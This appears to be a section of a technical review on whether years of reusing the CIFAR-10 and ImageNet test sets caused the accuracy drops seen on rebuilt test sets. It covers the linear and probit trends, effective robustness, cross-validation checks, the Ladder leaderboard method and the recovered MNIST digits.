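Every model that Recht and colleagues tested scored lower on the new images than on the old ones, but the ranking hardly changed. The old and new scores lie so close to a straight line that a model's new score can usually be predicted from its old one to within a point or two. Later studies found the same pattern in hundreds more models. The pattern weakens for models trained on much more varied data and for test images that look very different from the originals.

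### The drop in numbers

Recht and colleagues tested more than 30 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2, using published code and, wherever possible, networks others had already trained. The ImageNet models range from AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom by winning a 2012 competition, to the best networks of 2018. For comparison, they also tested the strongest methods from before the boom, random features on CIFAR-10 and Fisher vectors on ImageNet, which don't use deep networks. The table lists some of the models with their places in the full ranking.

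| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16, 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
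| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, depending on the model. Recht and colleagues report drops of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, although two of the best networks lost slightly less than 11. Even the smallest CIFAR-10 drop is too large to be chance, because the best model's 95% confidence interval on the new images is 94.5% to 96.4%, well below its old score.

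Top-5 accuracy also fell. The best ImageNet network went from 96% to 90%, about what the 2013 competition winner scored on the original images (89%). The researchers estimated that this loss equals roughly five years of progress.

The models that changed places had almost equal scores on the old test images. On ImageNet, NASNet rose from fourth to first and PNASNet fell from first to third, but their scores on the old images differed by only 0.4 points, and their new scores are the same to one decimal place. Rankings on ciFAIR were just as stable.

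### The fitted lines

Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two scores of all the models on each dataset. With accuracies in percent, the lines are

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

ResNet-110 scored 93.5% on the original CIFAR-10 images, so the line gives 1.69 × 93.5 − 72.7 = 85.3% on the new ones. It actually scored 85.2%. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and it actually scored 67.0%.

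A slope above 1 means that a model's lead on the old images grows on the new ones. The best CIFAR-10 model was 5.4 points ahead of a VGG network on the original test set and 10.6 points ahead on CIFAR-10.1. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet, both entirely above 1. More accurate models therefore lost fewer points. If later models owed their lead to tuning on the old test images, one would expect them to have lost more.

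Recht and colleagues conclude that models become more robust as they become more accurate, but this depends on how robustness is measured. The best CIFAR-10 model lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate had the largest relative increase. It rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8, compared with 2.3 for ResNet-110 and 1.9 for random features.

The straight lines also fail at the ends of the range. The ImageNet line predicts 18.8% for the Fisher vector method, which scored 24.1%. The CIFAR-10 line predicts a new accuracy below zero for a model with an original accuracy of 40%. Because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, a straight line can only approximate the relationship over part of the range.

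### A model in which every image has a difficulty

The fit improves when both scores are first converted to the probit scale. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$. The probit of an accuracy $\alpha$, written $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, is the $z$ for which $\Phi(z) = \alpha$. The probit of 50% is 0, of 84.1% is 1, and of 97.7% is 2. The scale stretches out the region near 100%, so a gain from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as a gain from 50% to 84.1%.

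Recht and colleagues give a simple explanation of how a line on this scale could arise. Each image $i$ has a difficulty $\tau_i$, and each model $j$ has a skill $s_j$. The chance that the model classifies the image correctly is $\Phi(s_j - \tau_i)$, which is 50% when skill equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as skill increases beyond that. The difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

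To get a model's accuracy on the whole set, note that $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw $Z$ is at most $s_j - \tau$, or equivalently that $Z + \tau$ is at most $s_j$. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, here with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$. The accuracy is therefore

$$\alpha_j = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

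On the probit scale this is just the fraction inside the brackets. For two test sets with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, eliminating $s_j$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,2}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,1}) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

Neither $u$ nor $v$ depends on the model, so all models lie on one line and keep their order.

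Suppose the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 on both sets, and the mean rises from 0 on the old set to 0.5 on the new one. The accuracy of a model of skill 1.5 falls from $\Phi(1.5/\sqrt{2})$, or 85.6%, to $\Phi(1.0/\sqrt{2})$, or 76.0%. A model of skill 2.5 falls from 96.1% to 92.1%. The weaker model loses 9.6 points and the stronger one 4.0, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. On a plot of new accuracy against old in ordinary percentages, the line through these two models has a slope of about 1.5.

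The published scores come close to this simplest case, in which every model drops by the same amount on the probit scale. Calculated from the accuracies in the table, the drops are between 0.45 and 0.47 for the CIFAR-10 models, from the best network down to random features, and between 0.31 and 0.36 for the ImageNet models. This suggests that the steep CIFAR-10 slope can be explained without special robustness in the better models, because an equal drop on the probit scale removes the fewest percentage points from models near 100% accuracy.

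Recht and colleagues had thought ImageNet networks might lose less accuracy, because ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and roughly 100 times as many pixels in each. In percentage points, the best ImageNet network lost almost four times as much as the best CIFAR-10 network, which lost few points because it started so close to 100%. On the probit scale, however, the drop was smaller on ImageNet.

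Recht and colleagues warn that their account "should not be seen as the true explanation". They chose the normal curve because it makes the algebra easy, and other S-shaped curves would produce similar lines. Their account also doesn't explain what makes an image difficult, and they assume that one scale of difficulty applies to every model.

### Why models get the same images right

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) replaced that assumption with two properties that researchers can check. They studied 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested.

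Better models correctly classify nearly every image that weaker models do. For each pair of models, Mania and Sra measured the share of images that the weaker one got right and the stronger one got wrong. It was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of them. If two models with 60% and 80% accuracy made their mistakes independently, the share would be 12%.

The other property is that the mix of images changes only moderately between the two test sets. Mania and Sra took models three at a time and grouped the images by which of the three classified them correctly. They set aside the images that all three got right and those that all three got wrong, because a change in either group moves all three scores equally. They then compared each remaining group's share of ImageNetV2 with its share of the original validation set. Across all 274,560 groups, the ImageNetV2 share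 was between 0.69 and 1.38 times the original share, give or take less than a percentage point. For 95% of the groups, it was between 1 and 1.25 times the original share, give or take half a percentage point.

An example shows how the two properties together produce a line. Suppose models A, B and C score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old images, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones do. Then B gets 10% of the images right that A gets wrong, and C gets another 10% right that B gets wrong. On the new set, each of these groups can shrink to 6.9% or grow to 13.8%. If both end up the same size, B lies halfway between A and C, on the line. In the worst case, one group is 13.8% and the other 6.9%, and B misses the line by about 3.5 points. With the extra allowance for small groups, B can miss by at most 5.5 points.

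This does not depend on how far A's accuracy falls. All three models could lose 12 points because the new set has fewer images that they all get right, and they would still lie on a line. Accuracy can therefore drop a lot without changing the models' order.

Neither nested mistakes nor a small change in the images is enough alone to keep models in order and on the line. Mania and Sra constructed three models with the same scores on the old test set but independent mistakes, and applied a change in the images no larger than the one they had measured. The middle model fell from 70% to 57.3% while the weakest rose to 64.6% and overtook it. When they kept the mistakes nested but allowed any change in the images, the scores could become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line.

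The argument is stronger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, some rare groups of images were up to 2.7 times as common in the new set, so the guarantee is too loose to be very useful, even though the actual scores still lie near a line. Mania and Sra also leave open whether the models are so similar because of their shared training images, their similar designs or something else.

The good probit fit in their analysis is weak evidence for the difficulty model's assumption that image difficulties follow a bell curve. For the ImageNet models, a straight line had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the new scores that it accounts for) of 0.988 with ordinary percentages and 0.998 on the probit scale. But two straight pieces joined at a bend fit almost as well as the probit line, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 in ordinary percentages.

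### Hundreds more models

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including many designed to cope with altered images. They fitted a curve to 78 models trained on the standard ImageNet training set with no special measures. On ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect, with an $r^2$ that rounds to 1.00.

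Taori and colleagues then used the curve as a baseline. If $\beta(x)$ is the new accuracy that an ordinary model with old accuracy $x$ would have, a model's effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)).$$

A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. The measure separates how good a model is in general from how well it handles the change in test data, while a raw score on the new images combines the two.

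Few models scored above the curve on ImageNetV2, and the main exceptions among the accurate ones had been trained on far more images. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it, several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above, and one trained on Google's collection of 300 million images was 1.1 points above. Another network trained on the same Google collection was 0.2 points below. More data helped in some cases, but even the largest gain was small compared with the 11-point drop in accuracy.

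CLIP departs further from the line. Mania and Sra identified it as the only model with improved robustness on ImageNetV2, and guessed that it correctly classifies different images than earlier models do. A later CLIP model, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on LAION and ImageNet pictures, scored 68.7% on the validation set and 59.7% on ImageNetV2. Its ImageNetV2 score was almost four points above the 56.0% the line gives, but still nine points below its validation score.

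Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, fitted probit lines to 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 219 on ImageNetV2, with $R^2$ values of 0.995 and 0.996. The models included nearest-neighbour lookup, random forests and logistic regression. On CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, these older methods followed the same line as neural networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the images moved it along the line but not off it. Similar design therefore can't be the whole reason the models fall on one line, which narrows the question that Mania and Sra left open.

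Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10. They gave the networks CIFAR-10 images and allowed only answers that matched a CIFAR-10 class. The accuracy gap between the old and new images was smaller than the usual linear trend predicts, but the networks still did worse on the new ones. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the drop comes from training on the original dataset and part from the new images being harder.

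Some changes do break the pattern. In Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue slides, models with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on slides from a new one. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the relationship between original and new scores, giving an $R^2$ of 0.44. The $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between neighbouring pixels as the images.

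Miller and colleagues had predicted that difference from a simplified mathematical case, in which the examples of two classes scatter evenly around two centres in $d$-dimensional space. On the new data, the distance between the centres changes by a factor $\alpha$, the scatter changes by a factor $\gamma$, and the centres also shift in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary and was trained without knowledge of that direction, the new probit accuracy is $\alpha/\gamma$ times the old one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The linear relationship no longer holds if the scatter changes shape, or if someone chooses the shift to hurt particular models.

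ImageNet-A is a test set containing only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 score barely above chance on it, while accuracy climbs steeply for stronger ones. The scores form two lines with a bend at the ResNet-50. Nobody chose the images for CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2 based on a classifier's mistakes, which is one reason to expect a single line on those test sets.

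### Images from a different source, and different classes

ImageNetV2 has the same classes and main image source as the original ImageNet, and nearly the same selection process, so it is an easy test of whether model rankings hold on new data. Two later projects used harder tests.

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, searched the 400 million web images of LAION for pictures whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet class and closely matched its definition. No one looked at the pictures to accept or reject them. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes. When each class counted equally, ImageNet models lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy on it, and most of the highly accurate ones lost at least 10. Weighting classes by their frequency in LAIONet lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points.

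Weaker models therefore probably lost less accuracy than stronger ones on LAIONet, whereas they lost more on ImageNetV2. Shirali and Hardt focus on the size of the drop, which they link to the greater variety of images within each LAIONet class. They report that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only about two points between ImageNet and LAIONet, but this comparison may be biased in CLIP's favor because its text features helped select the LAIONet images.

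In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the ranking of models depends on ImageNet. ImageNot is about as large as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but the two share no classes. A program selected the images by caption from LAION's collection of more than five billion, and nobody cleaned the labels. A network could tell ImageNot images from ImageNet images 97% of the time, whereas networks could tell old from new CIFAR-10 images only 53.1% of the time.

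Networks trained on ImageNet can't be tested on ImageNot because they predict a different set of classes. Salaudeen and Hardt instead trained nine designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to the more recent Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt. They set the same tuning budget for every design in advance, to avoid adjusting the settings until the familiar order appeared, and widened the search only if a design failed to train.

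The nine models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were far lower, from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for EfficientNetV2-L, against 57% and 85% on ImageNet, but EfficientNetV2-L was still about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet. When each model's accuracy is divided by AlexNet's, the results on the two datasets fit a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. Five of the models were also tested on ImageNetV2 and ranked in the same order: ResNet-152, Inception-v3, DenseNet-161, VGG-19 and AlexNet.

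This is good evidence that ImageNet's ranking of network designs doesn't depend on its particular photographs. But the study covers only nine designs, which Salaudeen and Hardt picked because each had been a notable advance. Large improvements are easier to reproduce than the half-point gains that separate many published models. The study also tests a different claim from that of Recht and colleagues, since a design that trains well on any large set of pictures may still produce a network whose accuracy falls when the pictures change.

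### A ranking that did change

*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) examined such small gains by comparing twelve methods of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. All twelve used the same network design, ResNet-50. The researchers added a final layer to each network, trained that layer on ImageNet's labels, and tested the network on the original validation set and several later test sets. The table gives accuracy on three of these sets, with the rank in brackets.

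| Method | ImageNet validation | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% (1) | 61.4% (1) | 19.2% (8) |
| SwAV | 75.0% (2) | 61.3% (2) | 19.3% (7) |
| MoCo | 74.4% (3) | 61.1% (3) | 26.1% (1) |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% (4) | 59.6% (7) | 21.6% (2) |
| VICReg | 73.2% (5) | 59.8% (4) | 21.1% (4) |
| BYOL | 73.1% (6) | 59.7% (6) | 21.4% (3) |
| OBoW | 72.8% (7) | 59.8% (5) | 19.7% (5) |
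| DeepCluster | 70.0% (8) | 56.7% (8) | 19.6% (6) |
| SimSiam | 67.8% (9) | 54.3% (9) | 18.4% (10) |
| SimCLR | 67.5% (10) | 52.8% (12) | 15.2% (12) |
| PCL | 66.8% (11) | 53.3% (11) | 19.0% (9) |
| SeLa | 66.5% (12) | 53.4% (10) | 17.4% (11) |

Five of the twelve methods changed rank on ImageNetV2. Ozbulak and colleagues read this as a sign that small gains on the validation set can mislead. The scores support that reading but don't contradict the earlier results, since the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99. Four of the five changes result from near-ties. Barlow Twins fell from fourth to seventh, but the methods ranked fourth to seventh are within 0.4 points of one another on the validation set and 0.2 points on ImageNetV2. The fifth change is clearer. SimCLR was a full point ahead of SeLa on the validation set but 0.6 points behind it on ImageNetV2.

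All twelve methods lost between 13.0 and 14.7 points, and all scored 0.2 to 1.9 points below the line that Recht and colleagues fitted to older networks. DINO, the best method, led SeLa by 8.6 points on the old images and 8.0 on the new, whereas a slope above 1 implies that its lead would grow. Twelve methods spanning less than nine points are too few to measure a slope well, but the slope for older networks evidently doesn't hold exactly for every group of models.

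The ranking changed considerably on sketches. DINO fell from first place to eighth, SwAV fell from second to seventh, and MoCo led by 4.5 points. The correlation with the validation scores was only about 0.6. The same thing happened on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The correlation was also about 0.6 on ImageNet-A, but no method classified more than 3.3% of those images correctly, so the ranking there means little.

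In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) reviewed much of the evidence on model rankings and listed LAIONet and ImageNot among the collections on which the rankings held. They conclude that an ImageNet score is a reasonable guide to which of two models classifies images better, but a poor guide to how accurate either will be on other pictures. The sketch results limit the first part of this conclusion, which is safest when the models' scores differ by more than a point or so and the new pictures are photographs.

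### Recent models

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to repeat the original test, but developers now mostly use it to test how well a model performs under altered conditions. *U-JEPA*, a November 2026 paper on learning from images and text together, lists ImageNetV2's 10,000 images under "distribution shifts", alongside sketches, renditions and two sets of unusually hard photographs.

Scores on the original images are now above the range used to fit the 2019 lines. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on ImageNet for a large network trained on web-scale data, with a simple classifier trained on its features. For that score, the straight line predicts 78.9% on ImageNetV2. Subtracting 0.35 on the probit scale, the typical loss in 2019, gives about 81%. The second estimate is probably better because straight lines become inaccurate near the ends of the range. The true figure could be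 higher still, since models trained on varied data tend to lie above the line. The gap would then be 8 to 10 points, somewhat smaller than in 2019.

Recent models have little room left to improve on CIFAR-10. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a self-supervised model with seven billion parameters, reports 99.6% accuracy on the original test images, against 99.3% for SigLIP, a model that learns from images and captions. Those scores amount to 40 and 70 mistakes in 10,000 images. For DINOv3, the 2019 line gives 95.6% on CIFAR-10.1, while the usual loss of 0.45 on the probit scale gives 98.6%. The three-point difference comes purely from the choice of scale. The same probit loss would put SigLIP at about 97.8%, or about 17 images behind DINOv3 on a test set of about 2,000.

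## Whether years of tuning on the same test set caused the drop

Tuning on the same test images probably explains very little of the accuracy drop. Models from the later years of tuning lost fewer points on the new images than earlier models. Three CIFAR-10 networks also scored as well on held-out training images as on the original test set. When researchers deliberately tuned CIFAR-10 networks on test images in 2026, scores rose by less than 0.2 points, compared with a typical drop of about eight points on the new images.

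### What the worry predicts

The usual advice, given in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is to keep test data in a "vault" until the end of a study. Researchers often ignore it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists several public examples. One is the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library. The example code checks the validation score after every pass through the training images and keeps the version of the network with the best score.

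Testing many models does little harm if researchers fix them all before looking at any score. With $k$ such models and $n$ test images, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. On 10,000 images, there is at least a 95% chance that 1,000 scores are all within 2.3 percentage points of the models' true accuracies. For a million models, the margin is only 3.0 points.

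The guarantee fails when researchers use earlier scores to design later models, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly it can fail. Suppose a competition has two possible labels, and a competitor who knows nothing about the data submits random answers, keeps every submission that scores above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. By luck, each kept submission is right slightly more than half the time on the scored examples, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. With 4,000 scored examples and 1,000 submissions, the combined answer would score about 61% but would still be right only half the time on other examples. The error from this attack grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than the error for models fixed in advance.

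If image classifiers had improved mainly through tuning on the same test set, more of the later models' scores would come from tuning, because they came after more rounds of it. Their lead over older models would shrink on new images, and in the extreme case vanish. A plot of accuracy on the new images against accuracy on the original test set would then have a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

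Individual techniques show the same pattern. Cutout, a form of data augmentation, blanks out a square patch of each training image. Recht and colleagues found in 2018 that adding it to a Shake-Shake network, one of the best networks of the time, raised accuracy by 0.12 percentage points on the original CIFAR-10 test set and by about 1.5 on CIFAR-10.1. The second gain is only about 30 images, but a technique that merely exploited the old test images should have gained nothing on the new ones.

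The slopes have two weaknesses as evidence. Harder images alone push the slope above 1, which could hide a modest amount of overfitting in the later models. Recht and colleagues also concede that any amount of tuning might inflate every model's old score by roughly the same number of points. If every old score were three points too high, for example, later models would still be better and the slope would not change. To test for this, they say, researchers would probably need a new test set drawn from exactly the same population as the old one.

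It is hard to see how tuning could have inflated the scores of so many kinds of model by the same amount. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 against accuracy on the original test set and found that nearest-neighbour lookup, which has very few settings to tune, lay on the same line as neural networks. It would be odd if it had gained as much from tuning as the networks did.

### Cross-validation on the original images

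Recht and colleagues used cross-validation, which comes close to the test they wanted. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into five parts of 10,000. In each run they held out a different part as the test set and trained on the other four plus the original test images, which kept the training set at 50,000 images. If people had fitted a network's settings to the quirks of the original test images, the network's accuracy should fall on the held-out part.

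| Network | Original test set | Five held-out parts | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6% | 93.5% to 94.0% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.7% | 96.0% to 96.5% | 89.7% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 97.2% to 97.4% | 93.0% |

The CIFAR team split its images at random, so each held-out part comes from the same population as the original test set. On average, the three networks scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on the held-out parts than on the original test set, so there is no sign of overfitting to that test set. The result is also evidence against a constant penalty.

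The check covers only three networks. Recht and colleagues also point out that people have tuned to the training images to some extent, since they often choose settings that make training fast and training accuracy high. Cross-validation can't detect the effect of duplicates, because a random split, like the original one, puts one copy of an image in the training set and another in the test set.

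For ImageNet, the team divided 250,000 training images into five parts of 50,000. They trained a ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out one part and adding the validation images to the training data. Its top-5 accuracy was between 92.55% and 92.62% on the held-out parts, 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2.

This result is less conclusive than the one for CIFAR-10 because ImageNet's training and validation images came from partly different sources. If the training images are slightly harder or easier to classify, that could hide a small amount of overfitting, but hiding a gap of nearly eight points would take an unlikely coincidence.

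### Re-tuning, retraining and telling old images from new

Recht and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy by changing a network's settings. If the original settings suited only the old test images, others should do better on the new ones. They trained a VGG network with every combination of seven learning rates, five levels of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and five levels of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). The best of the 175 combinations raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from 85.3% to 85.8%.

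That gain is about 12 images, and it is probably an overestimate, because the team picked the best of 175 results on the same images they used to measure the gain. The check makes it unlikely that badly chosen values of these three settings caused the drop. It doesn't cover the network's design, which researchers had also chosen using test scores.

Recht and colleagues next looked for a difference between the old and new images that a network could learn. They added 1,010 of the CIFAR-10.1 images to the training set, retrained the VGG network and tested it on the other 1,011. In two runs with different random halves, it scored 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. With so few test images, the margin of error is about two points either way, and the added images made up only 2% of the training data. The check therefore rules out only a difference that a network can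 learn from a few examples, such as an unusual colour balance. Recht and colleagues leave open that the populations may differ in a way the network could not learn.

The team trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones. The best network, which had already learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, was 53.1% accurate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 49.6% to 56.6%, so it may have done no better than guessing. The networks trained from scratch scored 50.1% and 50.3%.

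This is compatible with a distribution gap large enough to explain the whole drop, even though it seems to suggest that the two sets are practically identical. In the main comparison, the VGG network from the cross-validation table misclassified 7.0% of the old images and 15.1% of the new ones. A program that guessed "new" for every image this network got wrong and "old" for every other image would be right for 93.0% of the old images and 15.1% of the new ones, or 54% overall. A real difference in difficulty of eight points can therefore exist even if the best possible detector reaches only 54%, which is well within the confidence interval.

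The cross-validation results suggest that the drop comes mostly from a difference between the original and new populations of images, since the same networks did not lose accuracy on unseen images from the original population. The detector's result implies that this difference is subtle.

### Why reusing a test set may do little harm

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to protect competition leaderboards from attacks like the majority vote. The organiser reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Let $L_S(f_t)$ be the error of submission $t$ on the test set, $R_t$ the error that the organiser reports after it, and $\eta$ the margin. The rule is

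$$R_t = \begin{cases} [L_S(f_t)]_\eta & \text{if } L_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $[x]_\eta$ means $x$ rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Suppose the margin is 0.5 points and the best error so far is 7.0%. A submission with an error of 6.8% gets the answer 7.0%, so the competitor learns only that it was not a clear improvement. One with an error of 6.3% gets the answer 6.5%.

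With a margin of 0.5 points, the reported error can fall from 100% to zero in at most 200 steps, however many models people submit, so competitors get very little information to exploit. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error grows at most in proportion to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of test images. Because $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, even a huge number of submissions adds little error. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically from how much the new submission and the previous best differ from image to image.

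They suggest that this may also explain why reuse sometimes does no harm outside competitions. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues offer this as one reason why reuse did little harm to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the match is loose, because researchers see exact scores for all their own experiments, and many published gains are smaller than any reasonable margin.

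Recht and colleagues also suggest that researchers try only a narrow range of models. A vast number of neural networks are possible in principle, but nearly everyone trains with similar methods on the same images and discards networks that fit those images poorly. Overfitting to the test set requires a model whose test score is much better than its real accuracy, and this narrow range may contain few such models. Recht and colleagues could not tell from their experiments which explanation matters more.

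Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared the predictions of 66 ImageNet models from Recht and colleagues' study. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

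Testing many models on the same test set causes less overfitting when the models are similar. If a test set happens to contain unusually many images that are easy for one model, they will be easy for a similar model too, so testing both adds little chance of a misleadingly high score. Mania and colleagues calculate that, without accounting for similarity, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity they measured raises this number about fourfold. If all the models also got the same easy images right and made independent mistakes on the rest, the number would reach about 100 million.

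These counts apply to models that researchers fix in advance. When each choice depends on earlier scores, the calculation has to include every model they might have built had the scores been different, which can easily be more than 100 million models. Similarity between models still helps. Mania and colleagues examined an automatic search for CIFAR-10 network designs that uses earlier results to guide later proposals. Twenty of its designs, picked at random, had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of the images, compared with about 94% expected by chance.

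Comparisons between models also stay reliable through more reuse of a test set than the scores themselves do. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) gives an example in which one model makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test images and another makes 170. The weaker model gets 40 images wrong that the other gets right, and the other gets 10 wrong that the weaker model gets right. This is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it is weaker, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the confidence interval for the weaker model's error rate is already 1.5% to 2.5%, too wide to separate the two models by their scores alone. This is one reason why a much-used test set can still rank models correctly after its scores have become unreliable.

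The number of classes may also matter. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed theoretically in 2019 that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes. This may be because a random guess in the majority-vote attack is right half the time with two classes but only once in 1,000 times on ImageNet, so each score reveals much less about the hidden labels. If so, ImageNet should be better protected than CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

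### Kaggle competitions and the lost MNIST digits

Organisers of machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle divide the test data into two parts, both drawn from the same population of examples. Teams see their scores on the public part while they compete, and the private part decides the final ranking. Teams can tune only on the public scores, so a much lower score on the private part would be a sign of overfitting.

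In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs, one of the creators of ImageNetV2, and her colleagues studied about a hundred of these competitions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that teams' rankings on the public part predicted their rankings on the private part remarkably well.

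One competition Blum and Hardt examined, on predicting the quality of photographs, fits this result. It had 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The 50 best submissions generally did slightly worse on the 3,600 public examples than on the 8,400 private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The rankings barely changed when Blum and Hardt recalculated them with the Ladder.

Kaggle is a milder test than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, however, because it limits how often teams can submit.

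Yadav and Bottou studied a test set with a much longer history. MNIST is a 1990s collection of small images of digits handwritten by high school students and US Census Bureau employees. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou worked out how the creators had processed the original scans, then reconstructed the missing 50,000. Nobody could have tuned on these images. The table gives the error of models trained on the original MNIST training set.

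| Method | Released 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 (an early convolutional network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method did worse on the recovered digits, but only by 0.08 to 0.41 points. Their ranking stayed the same except that ResNet-18 and VGG-11, which were almost level, swapped places. Yadav and Bottou conclude that test sets do wear out with reuse, but that the problem is "far less severe than feared".

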